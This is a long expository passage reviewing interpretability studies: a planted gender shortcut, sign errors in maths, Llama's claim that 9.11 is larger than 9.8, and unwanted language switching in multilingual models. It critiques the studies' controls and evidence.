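Marks and colleagues tested their method on a shortcut they had planted, so they knew the correct diagnosis. They trained a small classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

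Marks and colleagues used attribution to find 67 SAE features that affected the classifier's decisions. Without seeing any biographies from the balanced test, a person looked at the passages that most activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, and judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted feminine words in women's biographies. The researchers set those 55 features to zero, and in one version also retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

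| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender agrees with it 50% of the time. Removing the features brought agreement close to that level, and retraining made the classifier about as accurate on profession as one trained on balanced data. Removing 55 random features instead left accuracy on profession at 61.8%. The method worked less well in Gemma 2 2B, where removing the chosen features raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining then raised it to 95.0%, so the removal had probably also damaged some useful information.

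This is good evidence that attribution and human judgment can find a real shortcut, but the shortcut was an easy one. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* shows that just deleting words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs." from the training data gave an accuracy of 93.7%, and that removing only the ten features closest to the input gave 85.6%, nearly as much as removing all 55. The features may have worked because they stood for particular words, and the method might do worse on a shortcut based on a more abstract concept. A reply to the critique accepts this possibility but notes that deleting words requires knowing about the shortcut in advance, while inspecting features can reveal one that nobody has noticed.

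### Sign errors in mathematics

Finding where a model makes an error doesn't guarantee that an intervention there will correct it. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions in which a model's only mistake is one wrong plus or minus sign. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of a single sign. The researchers collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts.

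For each solution, Agarwal and colleagues read the residual stream at every layer just before the sign and measured how strongly it favored the sign the model wrote. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The preference for correct signs usually peaked there too. They identified a few late MLP layers that contributed most and a direction in the residual stream that represents "minus". They then subtracted this direction at those layers while the model processed solutions with a wrong minus sign.

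On new solutions, the share of wrong minus signs that flipped to plus ranged from 4% to 93%. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rate, with 13 of 14 on integration by parts. Phi-4 had the lowest, about 4% on both tasks, although its errors were the most clearly located, with 97% and 100% peaking late. Before seeing the new solutions, Agarwal and colleagues registered their predictions, including that Phi-4's wrong signs would be hard to flip. Of 29 checks, 23 passed.

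The low rate in Phi-4 had two main causes. About 15 layers contributed to the sign, so changing a few left most of their combined contribution intact. The model was also extremely confident. On determinants, its median score for the wrong sign was 17.8 higher than for the right one, or odds of about 50 million to one. Setting the 15 most influential layers to their averages reduced this margin by only 1.34.

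Across all the models, subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs, so general disturbance can't explain why the original interventions worked. But when Agarwal and colleagues applied the original intervention to Llama's correct determinants, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs, which shows that the direction represented "minus" rather than "error". Testing only wrong answers could easily have led them to conclude that they had found the source of the mistake.

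In Qwen, two late layers pushed toward a minus sign whichever sign the model was writing. A layer between them strongly opposed this push when the model was writing a plus sign, and errors occurred when the opposition was too weak. An investigator looking only for unusually high activity might have missed this cause, because the push toward minus was just as present in correct answers.

These experiments involved whole layers and directions, and each measured the choice at one token rather than a complete new solution, so they don't show how often interventions on single neurons succeed. The problems they reveal still apply to neurons.

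### When an intervention misleads

Suppose that two security neurons both contribute to the refusal, and that its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4(a₁ + a₂) − 6)))

With both activations at 3, the refusal is practically certain. Setting either neuron to zero leaves the probability of refusal at 0.998, so each seems irrelevant when tested alone, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.002. Similarly, for the sign errors, removing the sign direction from any one layer did almost nothing in most models, but removing it from five layers together sharply reduced the preference for the wrong sign in Llama. The reduction was larger than for any of 40 random sets of five layers.

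An intervention can also fail because it is made at the wrong token. In Claude, for example, changing the rhyme features affected the last word only when it was done at the line break. Other neurons may compensate for the change. The effect may also be too small to alter the output, so it's better to record the change in log-probability than just whether the model still refuses. A failed intervention is evidence against a diagnosis only if it included the neurons likely to compensate, was made at the right tokens, and was strong enough to have shown an effect.

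A successful intervention is easy to overrate. The model may already have been close to producing a different output, or the neurons that changed the output may have been mislabeled. The intervention may also have damaged the model, so that it stopped refusing, for example, only because it could no longer interpret the question.

Several results together would make a much stronger case that the security neurons helped cause the refusals. On new knitting questions, resetting these neurons to their usual levels should reduce refusals, while resetting equally active gardening neurons should not. Raising the security neurons' activity on questions the model answers should make it refuse. If the label is right, resetting the security neurons should also weaken refusals of real requests for attack code, just as subtracting "minus" broke correct minus signs.

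Even then, the investigator would have to change the prompt to find out why the neurons were active. If writing "knit two together" instead of "k2tog" lowers both the neurons' activity and the chance of a refusal, the abbreviation probably started the problem.

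## Why a model said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In 2024 several leading chatbots answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 or 9.9. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) describes the mistake in OpenAI's GPT-4o, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao. Frontier models now rarely make this mistake. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly in a poll by the AI company Opper. But the same error in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is still useful for judging neuron-based diagnoses, because Transluce attributed it to specific neurons for off-topic concepts and measured the effect of turning them off.

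### The Bible neurons

Transluce published the case when it released Monitor. When Llama said 9.11 was larger than 9.8, Monitor's flagging tool showed neurons for the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. All three are linked to the numbers, because Americans write September 11 as 9/11, objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, and 9:8 and 9:11 can refer to Bible verses.

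Only the links to verses and dates, not the one to gravity, suggest why the model got the answer wrong. Verse 11 comes after verse 8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so a model that treated the numbers as verses or dates might rank 9.11 higher.

Transluce then asked the model 1,280 comparison questions, with different neurons turned off:

| Neurons turned off | Correct answers |
|---|---|
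| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54% to 57% |
| 500 Bible neurons | 76% |
| Neurons for three concepts | 79% in Transluce's table, 77% in its text |

Turning off the 500 Bible neurons, about 0.1% of the neurons in the model, removed almost half of the errors. If the 1,280 questions count as independent, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points. The results for random neurons are consistent with no effect, while the effect of turning off the Bible neurons is far larger than the margin. The further gain of one to three points from turning off the neurons for three concepts is too small to interpret.

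Neurons for climbing were also active on the questions, but they made no real difference to the answers. They are a better comparison than random neurons, many of which would have been nearly inactive.

Transluce's caveats about neuron labels apply here. The Bible neurons were also active on unrelated text, and influential neurons are often active below the range their labels describe, so the Bible neurons could have affected the comparison without the model treating 9.11 as a verse.

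Labels for similar SAE features suggest a more ordinary explanation. Neuronpedia has two automatic labels for one feature in layer 11 of the same Llama model: "legal code and bible verses", and a description of standalone numbers and numeric markers, such as chapter and verse or section citations. Another feature in that layer is labeled "lists and sequences" by one model and Bible-style verse references by another. If the Bible neurons are like these features, they may respond to any pair of numbers joined by a punctuation mark. In contract sections and software versions, 9.11 comes after 9.8. Turning off such neurons could correct the answer for the reason Transluce suggested, but the Bible would be only one example of what they represent.

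### The missing control

In all 1,280 questions, the number with one decimal digit was larger. A model that always chose the shorter decimal would have scored 100% without comparing any values. So when turning off the Bible neurons raised the score from 55% to 76%, it may have helped the model compare decimals, or it may have made the model more likely to name the shorter number regardless of the values.

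This second effect would account for the whole improvement if turning off the neurons multiplied the odds of choosing the shorter number by 2.6 on every question, because odds of 55 to 45 would become about 76 to 24. Suppose the unmodified model is right 90% of the time when the longer decimal is larger, as in 9.2 and 9.85. The same change would lower its accuracy on those questions to about 78%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would rise only from 72.5% to about 77%.

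The missing control is therefore a set of pairs in which the longer decimal is larger. If the Bible neurons were interfering with the comparison, turning them off should improve accuracy on the original pairs and leave it about the same on the control pairs. If accuracy falls on the control pairs, at least part of the improvement on the original pairs came from a shift toward choosing the shorter decimal.

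Two more kinds of pair help to separate the possible rules that a model might be following:

| Pair | Correct answer | Verse or version order | Longer decimal wins | Shorter decimal wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
| 9.2 and 9.85 | 9.85 | 9.85 | 9.85 | 9.2 |
| 9.8 and 9.05 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.05 | 9.8 |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.80 | 9.80 | No preference | No preference |

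Ordering the numbers like verses and preferring the longer decimal both give the wrong answer for 9.8 and 9.11, and the right answer for 9.2 and 9.85. They differ on 9.8 and 9.05, where verse order makes 9.8 larger because 8 is greater than 5, but a preference for longer decimals makes 9.05 larger.

In *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, Singhvi (2025) asked another small model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, questions of the form "Is a > b?" and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers. On decimals of different lengths, the model was right 100% of the time when the correct answer was "Yes" and 15% of the time when it was "No". Its overall accuracy of 58% on these questions mostly reflects a bias toward "Yes", so it is a poor measure of how well the model compares decimals. An unbalanced test with only "Yes" questions would have given the model a misleading perfect score. Turning off 50 neurons in the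 last layer, which Singhvi blames for the bias, improved accuracy. However, the model may have become more likely to say "No" without getting any better at comparing numbers. Overall accuracy can't rule this out even on a balanced test, since a change of preference alone raised it in the example above.

The order of the numbers also matters. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that when Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were given one worked example and asked to compare two numbers in different notations, they almost always chose the second. Each pair should therefore appear in both orders.

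Nobody seems to have published a version of Transluce's experiment that uses balanced pairs. The nearest thing is an anecdote in the comments on *Introducing Transluce*. A user asked Llama how many rs are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed clusters for currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This example has the same weakness as the decimal test, on a smaller scale. Without also asking about words that contain no r, we can't tell whether suppressing the neurons made the model better at counting or just more likely to give a higher number.

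### Reading 11 as a whole number

Other researchers have looked for the cause in how models represent numbers. The simplest explanation is that the model compares the parts after the decimal point as whole numbers, and 11 is greater than 8. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size as Llama. The model correctly wrote that both numbers start with 9, then concluded that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its internal computation, but here it is consistent with the answer.

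*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) attributes this mistake to tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". According to Ni, the model compares the last tokens and answers that 9.11 is larger. This is plausible for Llama, which has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the "11" in 9.11 is the same token as in "11 apples". But it can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a separate token for each digit and still compared 11 with 8.

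Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested how Llama 3 8B compares numbers after tokenization. They gave it pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. If the model compared approximate sizes, it should have made more errors on pairs like 121 and 122 than on pairs like 121 and 921. Instead, it made errors on 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds.

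They then trained probes to read each digit from the model's activations. Each probe maps the activations to a point on a circle, where the ten digits are evenly spaced:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt / 10), sin(2πt / 10))

On new numbers, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time. A version that used one circle for the whole number, with 2,000 positions instead of ten, succeeded less than 1% of the time. This test is strict, since an error of a tenth of a percent of the circle gives the wrong number. The low success rate shows that the exact value is hard to read this way, but the model could still represent the approximate value.

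To check whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva moved the point for one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit and drop any carry. For example, 375 should become 325. When the model then completed prompts like "375 + 0 =", it gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random number would match the intended one 0.1% of the time. The digits therefore have some effect on the output, though Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

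The study covered only whole numbers and left fractions to future work. Its findings also don't directly predict the decimal error. A model that compared 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit from the left would find that 8 is greater than 1 in the tenths place and answer correctly. To make the error, it would have to line up the digits after the point as if they were whole numbers, so that 11 has a digit in the tens place and 8 does not. The experiments didn't test whether the model gives these digits the right place values.

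*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two whole numbers below 100 by comparing internal representations of their sizes. By layer 13, the model represents each number's size along a single direction. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the two sizes, first within limited ranges of values and then over the whole range. When the researchers froze 12 of these neurons, changing the represented sizes had much less effect on the answer.

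This doesn't contradict Levy and Geva, because a model could use digits to recall or add exact numbers and use sizes to compare them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) cites work suggesting that number representations can combine string-like and numerical forms. Either kind of representation would produce the decimal error if the model treated the digits after the point as a whole number, so knowing which one it uses doesn't explain why it treats .11 as 11.

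A model may also represent a comparison correctly and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. It answered correctly only 55% of the time, but a probe on its activations identified the larger number 95% of the time. In Singhvi's Gemma model, the activations favored the right answer 80% to 90% of the time a few layers before the end, but accuracy on decimals fell to near chance in the last layer. These results fit the idea that something interferes with a comparison the model has already made, as the Bible neurons might. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and Yuchi and colleagues did not test decimals like 9.11.

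### The prompt format

The same Llama model can also get the question right, depending on the prompt's format. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, used three formats to ask which of 9.8 and 9.11 is bigger. The model was right when "Answer:" followed the question, wrong when the question was placed between "Q:" and "A:", and usually or always wrong in Llama's standard chat format.

Sandoval then tried to repair the error by copying activations from a run in the simple format into a run in the Q&A format. Copying everything from a layer made the model write gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention block in layer 10 produced the right answer, but doing the same in layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying from the Q&A format into the simple one caused the error. This suggests that attention in layer 10 carries some of the information that makes the model respond differently to the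 two formats.

The reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs are much weaker evidence for the repair than they appear. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, which means the software always picks the most probable token. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, so 1,000 runs provide little more information than one. The paper's confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% assumes that the runs are independent trials.

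Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. The paper gives the error rate in the chat format as 100% in one place and 95% in another, although repeated runs at temperature 0 should nearly always agree. It also compares six models using ten runs each and reports error rates such as 5% and 85%, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

A more useful test is whether the repair works on other numbers. Sandoval tried five pairs in the Q&A format:

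| Pair | Answer in the Q&A format | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Fixed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Not fixed |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not needed |

The repair therefore worked on one of the two pairs the model had gotten wrong. The paper reports success on four of the five pairs, but three of those were already right. It suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because of tokenization, but Llama has a single token for 10, just as it does for 9.

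In all five of these pairs, the number with one decimal digit is also the larger one, the same flaw as in Transluce's questions. The repair fixed only one pair, and in that pair the correct answer also came first. Copying the attention output could therefore have improved the comparison, made the model prefer shorter decimals, or made it prefer the first number.

The model answered correctly for 8.7 and 8.12, although the simplest version of the whole-number explanation predicts an error there, since 12 is greater than 7. A special association with 9.11, such as the September 11 attacks, might explain the error on 9.8 and 9.11, but it can't explain most of the errors. The model also failed on 10.9 and 10.11, and Transluce found errors on 45% of a much larger set of questions.

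Most surprisingly, Sandoval claims that the repair works with any eight of the 16 even-numbered attention heads in layer 10, fails with seven, and never works with odd-numbered heads. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the model's design gives even-numbered heads a different function. Sandoval reports testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, or about 6.6 million runs. Completing these in the four to five hours of computing time stated for the whole study would require more than 360 runs a second, yet Sandoval also reports processing prompts one at a time. The finding needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

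The effect of the format is easier to believe, because checking it takes only two runs and other models have shown similar sensitivity to wording. According to TechNode, ChatGPT and Kimi corrected their answers when users added "in terms of numerical value". Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake when 16x Eval, a company that sells a tool for testing models, asked which version is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. It treated the version numbers as decimals and chose 9.9. In both cases, the correct answer depends on whether the numbers are decimals or version numbers.

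### Which accounts are compatible

Most of these accounts could be true at once, because they describe different steps. The format of the prompt could influence whether the model treats 9.8 and 9.11 as decimals or as section numbers, and attention in layer 10 could carry that influence to later layers. Neurons with Bible labels could be part of how the model reads them as section numbers, and the model could then compare 11 with 8 by either their digits or their sizes.

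But the accounts imply different results if an investigator changes only one step. If the Bible neurons cause the difference between formats, they should be more active when the model gets the answer wrong. Sandoval came close to testing this by using Monitor to find neurons active on "9.11" and comparing ten of them in the simple and chat formats. The differences were small. The most active neuron, for example, went from 1.68 to 1.80. But the paper doesn't say which of the ten, if any, had Bible labels, and ten neurons are too few to tell us much about a group of 500. It is also unclear which prompts produced these readings, because an appendix gives the Q&A prompt as the example of the format that works, while the main results say that this prompt always fails.

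Steering eight neurons that were more active in the failing format did not fix the error either. This doesn't contradict Transluce's result, because eight neurons may have too little combined effect, and Sandoval selected them by how much their activity differed between formats rather than by their labels.

Testing the prompt with "Q:" and "Answer:", and with no prefix and "A:", would narrow down where the difference between the Q&A and simple formats arises. Later tokens can't affect the activations on earlier ones, and the endings, "A:" and "Answer:", come after the question, so only the "Q:" at the start can change the activations on the numbers. If only the ending affects the answer, then every neuron has the same activations on 9.8 and 9.11 whether the model then answers correctly or not. Bible activity on the numbers could still make the model more prone to the error, but it couldn't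 explain why one format fails and the other works.

A fuller experiment would use the four kinds of pair in the table of possible rules, with many different numbers, in both orders and all of the formats. It would have three parts:

1. Measure the activations of Transluce's 500 Bible neurons in each format, both on the numbers and on the last token before the answer. The attribution method that Arora and colleagues developed could also search for neurons that matter in only one format, whatever their labels.
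2. In the failing format, set the Bible neurons to their levels in the working format. If they cause the difference, accuracy should rise on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 without falling on pairs like 9.2 and 9.85. If accuracy falls on the second kind, the neurons affect a preference for longer or shorter numbers.
3. Repeat the layer-10 repair while holding the Bible neurons at their levels in the failing format. If the repair still works, it does not depend on those neurons. If it stops working, attention in layer 10 probably acts through them. Only Bible neurons in layer 10 or later can respond to the repair, because it does not affect earlier layers.

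The investigator should also ask questions for which 9.11 is the right answer, such as which of two verses, software versions, or contract sections comes later. If the Bible neurons help the model treat the numbers as positions in a sequence, turning them off should make it worse at these questions. If it gets worse only on verses, the Bible label is probably right. If it also gets worse on versions and contract sections, the neurons represent numbered sequences in general.

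## Answers in the wrong language

A multilingual model sometimes switches to a language the user didn't ask for, as when an answer in Thai contains a few words of Chinese. This failure is easier to diagnose from neurons than the decimal error. Chinese is a much clearer concept than whatever the Bible neurons respond to, and translations of the same sentences make good positive and negative examples because they differ mainly in language. A program can count the errors without judging what an answer says. The wrong language also starts at a particular token, so an investigator can check whether the suspected neurons became active before it.

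That check is necessary because Chinese neurons should be active on Chinese text, whatever caused the model to write it. In August 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a misconfigured server had occasionally given a high probability to tokens that the model should rarely produce. If that fault did not affect the activations, the model's Thai neurons would have been inactive until the first Thai character and active after it. Averaging their activations over the whole reply would have made it look as if these neurons caused the switch.

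### The rise before a switch

*SASFT* (Deng, Wan et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Alibaba, examined unexpected switches to Chinese, Russian and Korean. Each language has a distinctive script, so a tool can detect a switch from the characters alone. A single Han character counts as a switch if the answer should contain no Chinese. This method can't distinguish English from French, because both use the Latin alphabet.

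They chose features by the difference in mean activation between one language and the others, a score from an earlier study by Deng and colleagues. That study found that these features respond to context as well as to single words. In Gemma 2 2B, when a French or Korean noun followed Spanish text, the Spanish feature was more active on the noun and the noun's own language feature was less active. A Chinese feature could therefore plausibly become more active before any Chinese appears.

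Deng and colleagues collected answers that had switched to Chinese and averaged the Chinese feature's value at each position before the first Chinese token. The average rose as the switch approached in all five models, which came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The rise over earlier tokens is more informative than the value at the last token before the switch, which is less surprising because the model computes the probability of writing Chinese next at that position.

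They then tested the feature's effect by changing the residual stream x in the final layer, at the token just before the switch:

x′ = x − λd

Here d is the feature's direction and λ sets the strength of the change. Subtracting the Chinese direction reduced switches to Chinese, and a larger λ reduced them further. Subtracting the English direction made little difference, so a general disturbance of the final layer can't explain the result. But the test doesn't show what caused the switches. The model converts the final layer's vector directly into next-token probabilities, so subtracting a direction that promotes Chinese tokens would prevent a switch whatever caused it.

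*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released for seven of its models, repeats these findings and adds one case, in which a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked features by their activation on the answer and found a Chinese feature near the top. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. The suppression is useful evidence, but the ranking is not, because any answer containing Chinese will activate a Chinese feature. Ranking features on only the tokens before the first Chinese character would avoid this problem.

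### Values below the firing threshold

The rise is in the feature's pre-activation, the value that the SAE computes before it sets negative numbers to zero:

pre-activation f = w · x + b, activation a = max(0, f)

The vector w and the offset b are the encoder's weights for that feature. Suppose the pre-activation f is −9, −5 and −1 on the three tokens before a switch. The activation is zero on all three, so an investigator who recorded only activations would see no warning, but the rising pre-activation shows that the residual stream is moving toward the Chinese direction.

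The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* can also set positive values to zero, because they keep only the 50 or 100 largest values at each token. A Chinese feature with a positive pre-activation therefore has an activation of zero if enough other features have larger values.

An SAE's reconstruction is the same whether f is −1 or −9, so the SAE is not trained to make that difference meaningful. Negative values may therefore not track a concept, and this needs to be tested for each feature.

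### What the average leaves out

The averages include only answers that switched. The Chinese feature might rise just as much in some answers that stay in Thai, for example when they mention Beijing. A few very large values could also produce the average rise, and most switches would then come without a clear warning.

Both problems matter because switches are rare. In most of the tests by Deng and colleagues, fewer than 1% of answers contained one. Suppose an alarm based on the Chinese feature goes off before 90% of switches and also in 5% of the other answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers switch language, the alarm will catch 90 of them and go off falsely in 495 others, so only about 15% of its warnings will be right.

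### Training the feature to stay low

Subtracting a direction requires an intervention every time the model runs. It also took large changes to the final layer to reduce switching much, probably because earlier layers carry language features too. Deng and colleagues therefore trained models to keep these features low. On training text in any language j other than the unwanted one, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

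penalty = sum over the chosen features of max(0, f − α)

where α is the feature's average pre-activation on text in language j. If α is −6, a pre-activation of −2 adds 4 to the penalty, even though the feature is inactive. A pre-activation of −7 adds nothing. The main experiments used the top two language features in each of the last two layers.

They fine-tuned each model on about 210,000 or 110,000 examples, nearly half of them in the language whose intrusions they then counted. The table shows the percentage of answers with a switch after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the penalty, for the larger dataset:

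| Model | To Chinese | To Russian | To Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 → 0.42 (−43%) | 0.57 → 0.22 (−61%) | 3.45 → 0.73 (−79%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 → 0.41 (−47%) | 0.12 → 0.01 (−94%) | 0.81 → 0.13 (−84%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16 → 0.28 (−76%) | 0.67 → 0.28 (−59%) | 0.57 → 0.46 (−19%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 → 0.22 (−72%) | 0.19 → 0.03 (−85%) | 0.36 → 0.00 (−100%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 → 0.66 (−31%) | 0.16 → 0.07 (−56%) | 0.43 → 0.07 (−83%) |

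With the smaller dataset, the reductions ranged from 26% to 93%. Across both datasets, switching fell by more than half in 23 of 30 comparisons. Some of the percentages are based on very few switches. For Gemma 2 9B and Russian, the 79% reduction with the smaller dataset was a fall from about 14 switches to about 3 in 27,568 answers.

The penalty usually worked better than two methods that act on the output instead of the features. One lowers the probability of every token in the unwanted language, and the other uses reinforcement learning to reward answers in the right language. The reinforcement learning method was erratic, and in one test it raised Llama's rate of switching to Korean from 0.37% to 0.95%. It beat the penalty in two of the 30 comparisons: Llama's switches to Korean with the larger dataset (0.37% against 0.46%) and Qwen3-8B's switches to Russian with the smaller one (0.06%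 against 0.07%). Scores on multilingual benchmarks mostly changed by one or two points in either direction, so the penalty did little general damage.

The best evidence that negative values carry information comes from a version of the penalty that ignores them by fixing α at zero. In most tests, it was less effective than the version with average values. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised the rate of switches to Russian from 0.57% to 0.90%, while the version with average values lowered it to 0.22%.

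### Neurons and language confusion

Work on neurons has mostly studied a more common failure, in which a model trained mainly on English answers in English even when the prompt is in another language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) examines this failure in a version of Llama 3 8B. When prompted in 14 languages other than English, the model wrote only 36% of its lines in the right language.

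Much of the error depended on a single token. Nie and colleagues replaced the first wrong-language token with the token that a multilingually trained version of the model produced for the same prompt, then let the original model continue. Across 15 languages, including English, the share of correct lines rose from 40% to 73%.

The researchers also converted the residual stream after each layer into next-token predictions. English tokens dominated the predictions in the early and middle layers, even when the model went on to answer correctly. The intended language overtook English in the last few layers in correct answers, but not in confused ones. English activity in the middle layers is therefore normal for this model and would be a poor predictor of errors.

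To find the neurons involved, they measured how much each one raised the log-probability of the first wrong token:

importance = ln p(token with the neuron's contribution) − ln p(token without it)

The most important neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The method partly favors that result, because it converts each contribution directly into token probabilities and so misses earlier neurons that act through later layers. Nie and colleagues then set 100 neurons to zero, chosen in three different ways:

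| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Most often among the 300 most important for an answer | 35.8% |
| Highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Largest fall in importance after multilingual training | 77.8% |

The first group of neurons often had high importance scores, yet removing them had no effect. The most successful choice of neurons required a second model that had already learned to avoid the error, and investigators often won't have one. Accuracy also improved unevenly across languages, from 24% to 89% for Chinese but only from 24% to 40% for Korean. The edited model came within five percentage points of the multilingually trained one in only three of the 14 languages, although Nie and colleagues describe the two as on par for most languages. The side effects were small, with accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test falling from 46.4% to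 44.9%.

These numbers don't show whether neurons or features are better for diagnosis. The Llama model fell back on its main language in most answers, while the models in the Alibaba study added a foreign word or two in fewer than one answer in a hundred. The researchers also chose features that were active on one language, but chose neurons by their effect on a wrong token, so some of those neurons may not respond specifically to English. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that choosing neurons by activation confuses a neuron's preference for a language with its importance to that language, and instead choose neurons by the effects of intervening on them.

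Neither neurons nor features belong strictly to one language. When Le and Li masked the neurons relevant to one language, performance in that language fell most, but other languages were also affected to some extent. Deng and colleagues found that in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-best French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. High activity in such a feature during a Spanish answer would be no reason to expect a switch to French.

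Steering experiments show how strongly a language direction can control the output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found such directions in seven models from four families. In Qwen3.5-2B, adding the Chinese direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in answers to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random change of the same size. The added change was very large, at five times the average distance between English and Chinese text along that direction. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes a more realistic test, which sets the neurons for the target language to their usual averages and those for the source language to a neutral level.

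The most effective layers for switching the output language in Srivastav's experiments differed by model, language pair and direction. In Qwen3.5-2B, switching from English to Chinese worked mainly in layers 17 to 23, while switching from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range. An investigator can't assume that the best layer for one kind of switch will suit another.

An intervention that changes the output language doesn't prove that the targeted neurons or features represent language. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered features for informal style in nine languages, and about 10% of the completions switched from the intended language to another, mostly English.

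### Claude's Russian replies

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated with a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, so they didn't have to choose a language feature in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model:

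1. The verbalizer takes the activation vector h from one token and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector h′.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce ‖h − h′‖². A description that omits something important leads to a worse reconstruction, so training favors descriptions that preserve the information in h. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

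One of the English prompts that led to a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but that word did not seem to be the cause. The descriptions already referred to Russian on tokens before "vodka", which the word could not have influenced, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian.

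Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, respectively. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't naming languages at random.

From the early readings, the researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could predict the responses better by guessing the original language from traces in the translation. It would then learn to answer slightly unusual English in a foreign language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

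That discovery is the strongest evidence because it confirmed a prediction about something outside the model's activations. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would test directly whether they caused the switches. The five conversations have the same limitation as the Alibaba averages. All five ended in a switch, so they don't show how often Russian appears in an NLA's output when the model goes on to answer in English.

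### Invented details in the descriptions

NLAs often make false claims about the text they describe. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred on several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

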